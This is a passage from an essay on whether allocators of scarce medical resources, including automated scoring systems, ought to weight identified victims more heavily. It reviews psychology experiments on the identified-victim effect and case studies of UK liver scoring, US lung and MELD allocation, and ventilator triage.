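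Some philosophers would reject the starting point. Żuradzki examines the main defences of identification and finds none of them convincing. Tina Rulli and Joseph Millum, whom Charlton quotes, argue that identifiability is only a matter of how noticeable a victim's need is, which is no moral reason to favour anyone. Daniels needs only the weaker claim that a careful person could consider the arguments in good faith and accept either side. The disputes over concentrated risk meet that standard. It is less clear that the case for identification alone does, because many of its apparent defenders are defending something else.

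Even if the disagreement is reasonable, a city could treat *w* = 1 as the default until somebody justified a departure, instead of leaving the choice to a vote or a committee. Daniels's conclusion therefore needs a further premise about authority, that nobody may impose a contested weight on people who can't opt out unless those people have had a fair say. This premise is plausible for a city that controls all the public housing, but less so for a charity whose donors can give their money elsewhere.

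NICE accepts something like this premise. Its chairman, Michael Rawlins, wrote in the foreword to the NICE Citizens Council's *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008) that NICE and its advisers have "no special legitimacy" to impose their own social values on the health service. Yet NICE overruled the council on rescue in the same year, and the government has now set the standard cost limit. A representative group of citizens, an expert body that publishes its reasons and an elected government can each claim to be the fair process. People who reasonably disagree about *w* may also disagree about which of these should choose it, though they could probably agree that a software company should not choose it in secret.

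A public process can also be biased towards identified people. Patients with a rare disease and their families can testify at a hearing, but the people who will die because the money went to those patients can't, because neither they nor anyone else knows who they are. Choosing participants at random, as for a jury, and setting the weight before any particular patient applies would reduce this bias.

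The process must also produce an answer that software can use. The Citizens Council voted 24 to 2 that NICE should take the severity of a disease into account, but all 24 wanted committees to consider it alongside the other evidence rather than build it into the QALY calculation. An automated allocator can do this only by passing the case to a person. Otherwise it needs a numerical weight, and the same opinions can produce very different weights. If five citizens would give a rescue weights of 1, 1, 1.5, 3 and 10, the median is 1.5 and the mean is 3.3. Suppose the allocator faces 1,000 choices between rescuing one person and an alternative expected to save between zero and four lives, with the alternatives spread evenly over that range. Using the median would save about 31 fewer lives than a weight of 1 would, and using the mean about 660 fewer.

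## What experiments show about people's preference for identified victims

Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how people treat identified victims. In most of their experiments, participants rate causes or give away some of their own money. Only a few experiments require participants to divide a fixed amount of help, as an allocator must.

### Four explanations, one at a time

Jenni and Loewenstein tested each of the four differences they had listed between typical identified and statistical victims. In their first study, 86 people rated how important it was to prevent various deaths, without knowing which scenarios the researchers meant to compare. Another 41 people saw the scenarios in pairs and said which mattered more.

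Describing the victim vividly made no clear difference. One version of a road accident mentioned only an injured person, while the other described a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. Eight raters gave the secretary higher priority, 13 gave it to the anonymous victim, and 64 rated the two equally. Timing had the opposite effect to the one predicted. Stopping someone from being poisoned by a pesticide was more important than treating them afterwards to 28 per cent of raters, while 14 per cent thought the reverse. Certainty did matter, as 30 per cent gave ten certain deaths higher priority than ten expected ones and 7 per cent did the opposite. But this difference mostly disappeared among people who saw the two cases together.

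The share of the group that could be saved had the largest effect. One safety programme would prevent all 25 yearly deaths at a highway interchange, while another would prevent 25 of the country's 50,000 traffic deaths. Among the raters, 51 per cent rated the interchange programme higher and 15 per cent the national one. Among those who compared the two directly, 51 per cent preferred the interchange programme and 7 per cent the national one, so people kept the preference even when they could see that both programmes saved 25 lives.

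The second study questioned 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport. Some imagined that they ran a hospital and had refused a child with lead poisoning an expensive treatment with a 0.1 per cent chance of working. Others imagined refusing to pay for a screening programme when there was a 0.1 per cent chance that any local child would be exposed to fatal levels of lead. In both stories a child then died. The first group felt about 0.8 points more responsible on a seven-point scale. When Jenni and Loewenstein varied the four differences separately, only the share of the group that could be saved had an effect close to statistical significance. They concluded that this share might explain the whole effect, because an identified victim is a group of one, and saving that person saves the whole group.

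That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Nobody knows who will die at the interchange, so the victims are statistical in both programmes. The danger there is also spread across the many thousands of people who may drive through, rather than concentrated on 25. The programmes differ in the share of a problem that each one solves.

Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, found the same preference on a larger scale. People rated a project that could treat six of six patients at about 79 out of 100, and one that could treat six of 100 patients at between 44 and 50. A concern for fair chances does not explain this preference, because Stefánsson's square root formula ranks the project with 100 patients higher. The treatment raised survival from 20 to 80 per cent, so if doctors chose six of the 100 by lot, each patient's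 chance would rise from 20 to 23.6 per cent. Under the formula, together, those gains are worth 3.86, compared with 2.68 for treating six of six.

### Already chosen or about to be chosen

People can learn details such as a victim's age or sex from a name or photograph, and they may respond to those details instead of to the identification. Small and Loewenstein (2003) avoided this problem in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* by changing only whether the recipient had already been chosen.

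In one laboratory experiment, students each received $10 in tokens, and half of them then lost the money in a draw. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it, known only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. The average gift was $3.42 among the 39 students who drew first and $2.12 among the 37 who drew later. The effect size, measured by *Cohen's d* (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation), was about 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

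In a second experiment, researchers asked 234 people around Pittsburgh to donate to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for poor families. Everyone read the same descriptions of four families. One version of the letter said the charity had already decided which family would get the house, and the other said it would decide later. People gave an average of $2.93 when the charity had already decided and $2.33 when it had not (Cohen's *d* of about 0.26).

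These are the cleanest tests of identification, but they are small. In the first, the researchers assigned whole groups of students to one version, which makes the result less certain than 76 independent decisions would. In the second, the difference was only just statistically significant. The donors to Habitat for Humanity also never learned which family would benefit, only that someone else had chosen one. They may have been moved by the thought that a particular family was already waiting.

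### Rokia and the famine

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiments. People on a university campus earned $5 for filling in a survey and could then give some of it to Save the Children. Some saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and read that she faced severe hunger. Others read figures about the millions of people short of food in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia.

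In the first study, with 121 people, half also read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. In the fourth, with 165 people, some first answered questions about their feelings and others did arithmetic.

| What people did first | Average gift after reading about Rokia | Average gift after reading the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.83 | $1.17 |
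| Read the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Described their feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Did arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

The lesson almost closed the gap, but only because people gave less to Rokia. They gave hardly any more to the other victims. In another of the studies, 159 people read about Rokia, the statistics or both. On average, they gave $2.38 after reading about Rokia alone, $1.14 after reading the statistics alone and $1.43 after reading both.

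In an experiment reported in *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (Lee-Robbins and Adar, 2026), 460 people watched videos about hunger in Somalia and could then donate from a $2 bonus. They gave an average of $1.02 after a film about individuals and families, $0.86 after one made of charts and maps, and $0.75 after a mixture of the two. Only the difference between the film about individuals and families and the mixture was statistically significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence that statistics dampen the response to a story than that people generally prefer stories.

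Small and colleagues point out that nobody knows the correct amount to give, so the results cannot show whether people give too much to Rokia or too little to everyone else. They also suggest that stories like hers may be worthwhile even if they misdirect money, because people might otherwise give less in total. That is a good reason for a charity to put a child on its posters, but it doesn't apply to an allocator with a fixed budget. Money the allocator withholds from one patient goes to another, whereas the students who gave Rokia less kept the difference.

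Rokia also differs from the famine victims in several ways. She has a face and a story, she is one child, and a donor can imagine solving her whole problem. The experiments measure the combined effect of these differences.

### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, tested the effect of the number of victims separately from the effect of information about them. They asked people to help either one sick child or a group of eight, and gave some of them each child's name, age and picture. People gave considerably more money to a single child when the child was identified, but identifying all eight children in the group made little difference.

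The view that being identified gives a person a stronger claim doesn't explain why people would favour one identified child but not eight. On that view, each of the eight would have a stronger claim, just as each of the 33 trapped Chilean miners had whatever claim a single trapped miner has. If people favour only the single child, they are probably responding to how easily they can picture and feel for one person.

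The pattern itself may not be reliable. In a later replication, 1,835 Americans saw the same photographs and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would donate. They offered about $3 on average, whether there was one child or eight, and whether or not they saw who the children were. The $5 limit could have hidden some differences, since many people offered the full amount. But the experiment did detect that people offered less when the children had Russian names and nationality than when they were American (*d* = 0.24). So identifying a victim can also reduce help if it reveals something donors hold against them.

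Separate research examines "compassion fade", the tendency to help less as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, reports a negative effect of group size on helping. Because this effect concerns the number of victims, it is not further evidence of a preference for identified people.

### How large the effect is

A meta-analysis published in 2016 pooled 41 comparisons between identified and unidentified victims. The average correlation between identification and helping was 0.05 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.003 to 0.10), equivalent to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.1. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen an identified victim would be more generous about 53 times in 100.

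The correlation was 0.10 in experiments with a single identified victim and −0.09 in those with an identified group. It was 0.07 when people saw a photograph and 0.01 when they got only details such as a name or an age, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The true correlation may be even lower than 0.05. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed the same results and adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings rather than null ones. They estimated a correlation of 0.002 and found that the data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

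They also repeated the Rokia experiments in a preregistered study, with the design and analysis fixed in advance. Identification explained none of the variation in donations, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.3 per cent. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. However, the donations were hypothetical, whereas the original participants gave real money. Among the pooled studies, the average effect was clearly above zero only in those with real donations, where the correlation was 0.08.

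Other studies have also found little evidence of this preference. *The elusive power of the individual victim* describes two experiments in which appeals about one person did no better than appeals about many. In the more recent experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a picture of a child made people more emotional but no more willing to donate. In one of those experiments, people were less willing to donate after reading a letter from the parents of a child with cancer than after reading about the hospital's work.

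None of these studies tested Small and Loewenstein's result, so they don't refute it. The 2016 meta-analysis included only experiments that identified victims through personal information, and it left out the students who had lost their tokens because they did not count as victims. The null results therefore show that faces and stories add little on average, but they are weaker evidence on whether it matters that someone has already been chosen.

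### When people have to compare

Someone who reads only about Rokia doesn't have to say whether she should come before anyone else. Psychologists call judging one option on its own *separate evaluation*, and contrast it with *joint evaluation*, in which people see both options side by side. In separate evaluation, a feature can influence people because it is easy to react to, even if few of them would defend it as a reason. By contrast, most people agree that the number of lives saved matters, but it is hard to tell whether three patients are many or few without a comparison.

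Erlandsson used both methods, along with a forced choice between two projects, in ten studies with 9,187 people. Two of the studies concerned identified patients, who were children with cancer in one and adults with Covid-19 in the other. People who saw only one project rated it higher if it would treat three identified patients rather than three unidentified ones (87 against 80 out of 100 for the children, and 70 against 60 for the adults). But they did not give significantly more of a hypothetical budget to the project with identified patients.

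When people saw both projects and could divide the money between them, 68 per cent split it equally, 27 per cent gave more to the identified patients and 5 per cent gave more to the others. When they had to choose one, 68 per cent chose the identified patients. Many of them seem to have used identification to break a tie.

The result was very different when the choice was between one identified patient and three unidentified ones. In each study, only 13 per cent chose the identified patient. People who could divide the money gave that patient's project about 30 per cent of it, close to the 25 per cent it would get if every patient were allotted an equal amount.

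Other features had much more influence when they conflicted with numbers.

| Feature of the favoured patients | Chose them when numbers were equal | Chose them when it meant treating fewer | Numbers in the unequal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified | 73% and 65% | 13% and 13% | 1 against 3 |
| Relatives | 86% | 70% | 1 against 3 |
| Ill now, not in a year's time | 99% | 80% | 4 against 6 |
| Children | 89% | 60% | 4 against 6 |
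| All or most of those in need | 84% and 77% | 46% and 38% | 4 against 6 |

The rows with different numbers are not strictly comparable, since giving up two patients in six is a smaller sacrifice than giving up two in three. But the contrast with relatives is fair and large. The preference for people who are ill now also suggests that urgency accounts for much of people's desire to rescue.

These choices come closer than any donation experiment to measuring the identified-person weight. Someone with a *w* above 3 would choose one identified patient over three others. About seven in eight people did not, so their *w* is at most 3 if they accept the usual sums. The equal splits suggest that for most of them it is 1, or so close to 1 that it only breaks ties. But nobody in these studies had to choose between one identified patient and two others, so a weight of 1.5 or even 2.5 remains possible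 for some of them.

Experts such as doctors may also make inconsistent decisions about the same patients, depending on whether they consider them individually or as a group. In 1990 the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky gave doctors the same medical problems, described as affecting either one patient or a group of similar patients. Doctors who considered one patient gave more weight to that patient's personal concerns, while those who considered a group gave more weight to general effectiveness. For example, doctors were more likely to order an extra test for an individual. The study did not set one person against others, so it cannot be used to estimate *w*.

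A caseworker who hears one applicant's story is in a similar position to the people who read only about Rokia. Software that ranks all 400 applicants has the information for a joint evaluation, but it may not use that information well. Researchers have begun to test language models on choices like Erlandsson's.

### Do psychological origins undermine the intuition?

Some people think that an allocator should favour identified victims because it seems obvious that a trapped miner comes first. A critic can use the experiments to argue that this intuition is poor evidence:

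1. The intuition comes largely from sympathy, which responds to things like faces, single victims and the share of a problem that one can solve.
2. These things do not affect how strong anybody's claim to help is.
3. An intuition that responds to irrelevant things is unreliable, so it gives little support to a *w* above 1.

The first premise depends on the contested experiments. If faces and stories have almost no effect, they cannot explain why so many people would rescue the miner. A critic therefore cannot consistently argue both that people hardly favour identified victims and that they do so because of an irrational bias. The null results still count against the intuition, because they suggest that fewer people share it than philosophers assume. They may also mean that cases such as Jessica McClure's are exceptional, since most sick children with names and photographs never attract that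 kind of attention.

The second premise is more secure for some causes than for others. Jenni and Loewenstein consider what each of their four explanations would mean for policy. If vividness were the cause, following the preference would let media coverage decide who gets help. They are almost as doubtful about the share of the group saved, because people can draw the boundary of a group wherever they like. The 25 deaths at the interchange are 100 per cent of the deaths there but 0.05 per cent of the deaths in the country. Advocates would have a reason to choose whichever description suited them. They would also have a reason to publicise the identified people their policy would save and to point out that nobody can name the people it would harm.

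Defenders of this preference can reply that sympathy may be the right response to someone in danger, and that the failure is feeling so little for everyone else. The Rokia experiments give this reply some support, because people who thought harder about their donations gave less rather than becoming impartial benefactors. But if the failure is feeling too little for statistical victims, the remedy is to care about them as much as about Rokia, which again means giving them equal weight.

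The argument is weakest against theories that do not rely on the intuition. Frick's case for the trapped miner depends on how strong each person's complaint is, and Stefánsson's depends on how much a chance of survival matters to someone who has almost none. A survey in which everyone chose to save three strangers would refute neither. But neither can be credited with explaining a widespread preference for identified people, because the experiments do not establish one strong enough to outweigh saving more people.

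Supporters of equal weight should also be careful about claiming that these experiments prove them right. Joint evaluation draws attention to numbers, and describing two projects by how many patients they treat leaves out much that a defender of rescue cares about, such as how long each patient has left to live. Still, an allocator has to make comparisons, and people who see both options at least know what they would give up by choosing either one. Their choices are better evidence of what they would accept in a public rule than their reactions to one patient at a time.

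### Why identification is hard to isolate

Researchers cannot logically vary all four differences independently because, as Jenni and Loewenstein note, a victim who is certain to die automatically makes up the whole of their own reference group. Most experimenters also have a practical reason to add photographs and stories. They want to know what raises money, and charities do not send out appeals for people identified only by a number.

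An experiment that isolated the moral question would need to use a fixed budget instead of donations, identify people by record number alone, and keep the danger, its timing and its concentration the same for everyone. Participants could then choose between one person whom a draw had already picked and some number of people whom a later draw would pick. Raising that number until they switched would give an estimate of *w*. None of these studies combines Small and Loewenstein's method of identifying people by a draw with Erlandsson's forced choices.

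## Organ allocation and hospital triage by score

When an organ becomes available, software usually ranks the patients on the transplant waiting list using their individual records. Every patient on the list, whether first or 40th, is therefore already identified to the system. A newspaper story about the patient in 40th place makes that patient known to the public, while the 39 people ahead remain unknown, but it doesn't turn a statistical person into an identified one. The only statistical rivals for the organ are people who haven't joined the list yet, such as someone who will have sudden liver failure next week.

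An appeal on behalf of one patient can give an allocator reason to change its decision if the appeal exposes a mistake in the score or supplies a relevant fact that the score leaves out, but not if it only makes the patient better known.

### How the UK ranks liver patients

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, replaced regional lists for livers with a national scheme based on a *Transplant Benefit Score*. Its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the current rules. The software first removes patients whose blood group doesn't suit the liver or whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms. For each remaining patient, one statistical model predicts survival without a transplant, and another predicts survival with this particular liver. The score is the second prediction minus the first. The highest scorer's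 hospital has 45 minutes to accept the liver before the offer passes to the next patient.

Both predictions cover only five years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*. If a patient would probably live for one of those years without the liver and for four and a half with it, the predicted benefit is three and a half years. The models now use 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood results and any tumours, and six about the donor. If two scores match to five decimal places, the patient with the lower registration number comes first.

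Many livers bypass the score. People with sudden liver failure have priority over everyone else. When a donor's heart has stopped before the donation, the liver goes to a hospital, whose doctors choose the recipient. For each liver that reaches the main adult list, the software makes a random draw with a 10 per cent chance of sending it to people with "variant syndromes", whose need the usual severity measure doesn't capture. The software ranks this group by waiting time. Between 2018 and 2025 the draw sent them 491 of 4,910 livers. The draw is a weighted lottery of the kind Stefánsson recommends, except that the odds follow each group's share of new patients instead of the strength of anyone's claim.

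### Why younger patients scored low

The five-year limit excludes most of what a young patient would gain. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for three years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live for one year without it and 12 with it. The younger patient gains 37 years and the older one 11. Within the first five years, however, the younger patient gains only two years and the older one gains four, so the older patient gets the liver.

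Predictions for real patients follow this pattern. For patients aged 60 or over at Edinburgh's transplant unit, the models predict a median survival of 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For those aged 25 to 49, they predict 861 and 1,573 days. The median score is 1,317 days in the older group and 706 in the younger, although the two groups are equally ill by an established measure of liver disease.

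Narayanan, Wang and colleagues also point out, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, that about 85 per cent of recipients survive for five years, so predicted survival after a transplant is nearly the same for most groups. Differences in the score therefore come mainly from how soon people would die without one. As a result, a formula meant to measure benefit mainly measures danger, which brings it closer to the rule of rescue than its designers intended.

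BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports how the scheme affected waiting times. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 172 days on average, roughly 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap later grew to 156 days. Olive McGowan, NHS Blood and Transplant's chief nurse, defended the scheme, saying it must stop people from dying on the list. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said any change that favoured one group would disadvantage another.

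Menon is right about the trade-off, but it doesn't justify choosing five years. NHS Blood and Transplant used that window because it had data for the period and longer follow-up was not readily available. Nobody seems to have decided that a young patient's survival after five years should not count. Even within five years the evidence was limited, because few patients stay on the list for more than two years without a transplant. The service later filled in the rest of the survival curve using other registries and clinical judgement.

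The benefits of the scheme are also harder to measure than its defenders suggest. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it saves more lives than the old system, but suspect that better predictions of need or the move to a national list explain the improvement. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) found that between 6 and 12 per cent of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Before the scheme, the figure was 10 to 11 per cent. The pandemic disrupted some of the later years, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show how much the scheme helped.

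### Sarah Meredith and the cancer patients

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with a rare complication of cystic fibrosis, became the public face of the age problem in 2023. She had joined the list in July 2021 and moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital. According to the *Financial Times* investigation that Narayanan and colleagues discuss, she learned by accident that a score would decide her place. Officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. She then found an online calculator, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison's team, and saw how age affected the result. Her doctors could not override the score, and there was no appeals process.

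Meredith's case exposed a flaw that affected many other people. A patient group had already warned in 2015 that a five-year limit would underestimate what young adults gain, but the warning named no patient and changed nothing. Publicity was useful here because it got people to examine an argument they had already received. Giving Meredith the next liver without changing the formula would have been harder to justify, since other young patients had the same complaint.

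Some of the coverage overstated the problem. One liver specialist said that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, but NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three years. Another 285, about two-thirds of the recipients in that age group, had received them through other routes.

A separate fault affected patients with liver cancer. Other things being equal, the models predicted that a patient would live longer on the waiting list with cancer than without it. That made a transplant look less beneficial for cancer patients, and they rarely received a liver through the score in its first three years. The service had fitted separate models to cancer and non-cancer patients, so the error wasn't obvious from either model alone. Attia, Rowe and Harrison argued for more transparency about such results in *Implausible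 algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023).

The service noticed this problem through its own monitoring, which showed how few offers cancer patients were getting, and didn't need a patient's case to become famous first. In November 2019 it agreed to set up a working group, and new estimates came into use in October 2022. In May 2023 the service also stopped counting whether a non-cancer patient was in hospital.

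A wider review followed. PSC Support (2025), a charity for people with a disease of the bile ducts, published a joint response from patient organisations, which found the weights unclear and said that some groups of patients still waited much longer than others. The review is now complete, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* names Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 critique, as one of two people leading the changes. In mid-2026 NHS Blood and Transplant still said on its website that the scheme used the Transplant Benefit Score to match livers to patients.

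### What counts towards a lung in the United States

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for allocating organs, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. Since 2023 each lung candidate has had a Composite Allocation Score, which software recalculates for every donor. In November 2025 the OPTN board voted to change the score's weights, and the change took effect in May 2026. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives both sets of weights.

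| Component | What earns points | Old share of points (%) | Current share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | A lower chance of surviving the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | Longer expected survival over five years | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology | A blood type, antibodies or height that few donors match | 15 | 14.2 |
| Patient access | Being under 18, or having once donated an organ | 25 | 23.6 |
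| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

Being under 18 accounts for 18.9 of the points for patient access. The points for biology are also a deliberate departure from adding up expected benefits. They help patients who would otherwise wait longer because few lungs suit them, whether or not those patients are known outside the hospital.

The new weights can reverse a ranking even when nothing about either patient has changed. Suppose a distant candidate has 60 points for medical need and the other non-geographical components, plus two of the ten points for efficiency, while a nearby candidate has 52 and nine. The distant candidate ranks first, 62 to 61. If both keep the same fraction of each component's points under the new weights, the nearby candidate ranks first, about 62.6 to 59.7.

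HRSA linked the 2023 system to a rise in organs going to patients out of order, and the OPTN board wanted to shorten journeys and improve compliance. But the OPTN's lung committee unanimously opposed the change. In a letter that 17 other patient groups supported, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) cited modelling that predicted more deaths among hard-to-match candidates, and argued that the problem of out-of-order lungs had largely resolved itself. The original score seems to have worked fairly well. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early results, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

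In a public comment on HRSA's page, William Simmons, a patient with a rare genetic mutation, wrote that he had almost died while waiting and that people in his situation would die under the new weights. His experience alone cannot show that the weights are wrong, because a patient who lives close to a donor hospital could describe an equally narrow escape. But it draws attention to the group for whom the modelling predicts harm.

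Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, described a flaw that showed up in the totals but that no single patient could have detected from their own wait. Soon after the 2023 system began, transplants fell among people with blood type O, because the designers' simulations had underestimated the effect of removing a rule that favoured type O patients. The OPTN raised the points for blood type that September, and the latest change lowered them slightly.

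The directors of a lung programme in Tampa made the opposite complaint to the one about British livers, arguing that counting five years of survival after a transplant disadvantages older patients, whose expected survival is shorter. Both systems use a five-year window, but the British models predict almost the same survival for young and old recipients, so most of the difference in their scores comes from the danger of waiting. The choice of which outcome to predict, and how far ahead, can therefore favour either age group even if the code contains no explicit preference about age.

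In 2026 HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirmed that the new weights apply to everyone on the list, even though the proposal was still in the formal policy process. Patients with approved exceptions keep the same percentage of the points available in each component, so their extra points shrink along with everyone else's.

### Extra points for individual liver patients

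American hospitals rank most liver patients by a score called MELD, which uses blood tests to estimate how likely someone is to die soon without a transplant. Some patients are in more danger than their score indicates. For example, someone with a small liver tumour may have good liver function and a low score, but the tumour could grow until a transplant is no longer possible. In such cases, the hospital can request an exception. A national board of liver specialists reviews these requests, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS). It replaced regional boards in 2019.

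This kind of appeal supplies a missing fact. But once a board accepts that a score is too low, it must still decide how many points to add, and any extra transplant for one patient makes another wait longer. *MELD Exceptions and Rates of Waiting List Outcomes* (Massie et al., 2011) examined the records of nearly 89,000 adult candidates from 2002 to 2010. In the later years, patients with exceptions for liver cancer had less than half the odds of dying on the list that other patients of equal priority had, and 1.65 times the odds of getting a transplant. Patients with exceptions for other conditions had a similar advantage. If the extra points had matched the extra danger, patients with the same priority should have died at about the same rate.

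Exceptions for conditions other than liver cancer also became more common, rising from 7 per cent of patients in 2002 to 13.5 per cent in 2008. The share varied between local areas, from none to 13 per cent. As more patients receive extra points, everyone else needs a higher score to reach the front of the waiting list. A patient whose hospital rarely asks for exceptions can therefore move down the list even if his health and score stay the same.

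The OPTN responded by limiting the advantage. From 2015 most liver cancer patients had to wait six months for their extra points, and the OPTN capped their scores. In 2019 it set most exception scores three points below the median score of recent recipients. This is a better way to account for individual facts than letting each doctor argue for more points, because the size of the adjustment no longer depends on how persuasive the doctor is.

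The UK decides who may join the liver transplant list separately from who comes first on it. If a patient doesn't meet the normal entry criteria, a transplant centre can appeal to a national panel. Each of the seven liver transplant centres has one vote on the panel, but the centre making the appeal cannot vote. Between 2011 and 2020 the panel approved 128 of 149 appeals, and 90 per cent of the adults who then had a transplant were alive five years later. These results suggest that the appeals identified people whom the criteria had wrongly excluded. Approved patients are normally ranked by the same rules as everyone else. The selection policy that took effect in March 2026 keeps a route for exceptional cases (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025).

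British rules protect one kind of identified patient. If a hospital has accepted a liver for someone and a new patient then arrives with sudden liver failure, the new patient's doctors may ask the first hospital to give up the liver. But if the first patient already knows about the offer, NHS Blood and Transplant requires both surgeons to agree before anyone withdraws it. The reason resembles Suikkanen's point about assurances, in that the first patient has a promise to rely on and is not merely easy to identify.

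### Sarah Murnaghan's lungs

In 2013 Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, was close to death in the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. American rules ranked lung transplant candidates aged 12 and over by a score based on urgency and likely benefit. Younger children were offered lungs from young donors first, but few such lungs became available. They could be offered an adult's lungs only after local candidates aged 12 and over had declined them, however ill those candidates were.

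The rule had some medical basis. Few children under 12 needed lungs, which made it hard to calibrate a score for them, and surgeons usually have to trim adult lungs to fit a child. But neither reason justifies ranking every child behind every adult. Sarah's parents started a public campaign and asked the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, to intervene. Sebelius declined, telling Congress that 40 seriously ill people in Pennsylvania were also waiting and that three other children in the same hospital were as sick as Sarah.

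The parents went to court, and on 5 June federal judge Michael Baylson ordered the government to stop applying the age rule to Sarah. The next day he extended the order to Javier Acosta, an 11-year-old in the same hospital. On 10 June the OPTN created a temporary procedure that let any child under 12 ask a review board for a place among the older candidates. Sarah received an adult's lungs two days later. They failed, and surgeons gave her a second pair on 15 June. She went home that summer.

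The appeal was right that the rule used an age limit instead of comparing the urgency of a ten-year-old's need with that of a twelve-year-old's. The OPTN made the review procedure permanent in 2014. The composite score now gives points to every candidate under 18, so a child no longer needs a publicity campaign to benefit.

The court orders are harder to defend, because they began with named children rather than the rule. For a few days, two children could compete for adult lungs on terms that other children could not. A court can decide only the cases brought to it, and waiting for a full review might have killed Sarah. Still, the judge could hear from Sarah's lawyers but not from the patient who would have received the first pair of lungs. That patient was a specific person on the list, but nobody outside the system knew which one, and perhaps the patient didn't know either.

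### What publicity can buy

Publicity sometimes gets a patient an organ without any change to the rules. In 2004 Todd Krampitz, a 32-year-old Texan with liver cancer, advertised for a liver on billboards in Houston. His campaign reached the family of a dead donor, who chose to give him the liver ahead of everyone else on the list, as American rules allow. He had the transplant that August and died the following spring. The campaign had not revealed a fault in the score or added a medical fact.

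Morally, it matters whether such campaigns create an additional organ or redirect an existing one, but it is often impossible to find out which happened. A defender could argue that the family might otherwise have refused to donate, in which case Krampitz's transplant took nothing from anyone and one more patient came off the list. This defence fails if the family had already decided to donate.

When the supply of organs is fixed, favouring a publicised patient means denying an organ to someone else. At the median scores from Edinburgh, a transplant gives a patient aged 25 to 49 a predicted 706 extra days within five years, and a patient aged 60 or over 1,317. If a hospital gave a liver to the younger patient because she had been on television, it would forgo 611 days of predicted benefit and treat each of her days as worth nearly two of the older patient's. This ratio is a weight for fame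 rather than the identified-person weight *w*, because both patients are identified to the hospital.

Some patients can also get publicity more easily than others. A campaign needs relatives with time, a story that reporters can tell in a few sentences and, for a court order, a lawyer. An allocator can accept new medical facts from a publicised patient and check whether they apply to other patients, as the OPTN roughly did five days after the first court order. It cannot similarly use the number of signatures on a petition.

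### Ventilators and patients who have not arrived

Pandemic triage did involve statistical lives. In the spring of 2020, hospitals prepared for a possible shortage of ventilators. New York's 2015 guidelines recommend checking each ventilated patient after 48 and 120 hours, and allow doctors to give the ventilator to someone else if the patient isn't improving enough. A doctor who expects more admissions has to compare the person in the bed with patients who may arrive tomorrow.

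Suppose the last free ventilator would raise today's patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points. There is an 80 per cent chance that a patient will arrive tomorrow whose chance it would raise by 60 points, and nobody else will need it. Keeping the ventilator free saves 0.48 lives on average, compared with 0.30 for using it now, so an allocator with *w* above 1.6 would treat today's patient. If the ventilator is kept free, there is a one-in-five chance that nobody comes, in which case it goes unused and today's patient may die without it. Zameska's priority for people who certainly exist would matter here, but not in a choice between two people on a transplant list, who both certainly exist.

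Many American states planned to rank patients by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which gives each of six organ systems zero to four points according to how badly it is failing. Doctors developed it in the 1990s to describe how ill intensive care patients were, not to choose between them. *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana et al., 2021) tested SOFA on about 113,000 admissions to 27 hospitals. The score overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. Under the triage categories examined in the paper, this error would have wrongly denied top priority to about 9 per cent of all Black patients.

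An individual appeal would probably not have revealed this pattern. A Black patient with a poor score might really have been likely to die, and a doctor who argued that the patient looked stronger than the score suggested would have sounded like any other doctor favouring a patient. Researchers found the pattern only by comparing thousands of predictions with actual outcomes. American hospitals mostly avoided having to ration ventilators by these scores.

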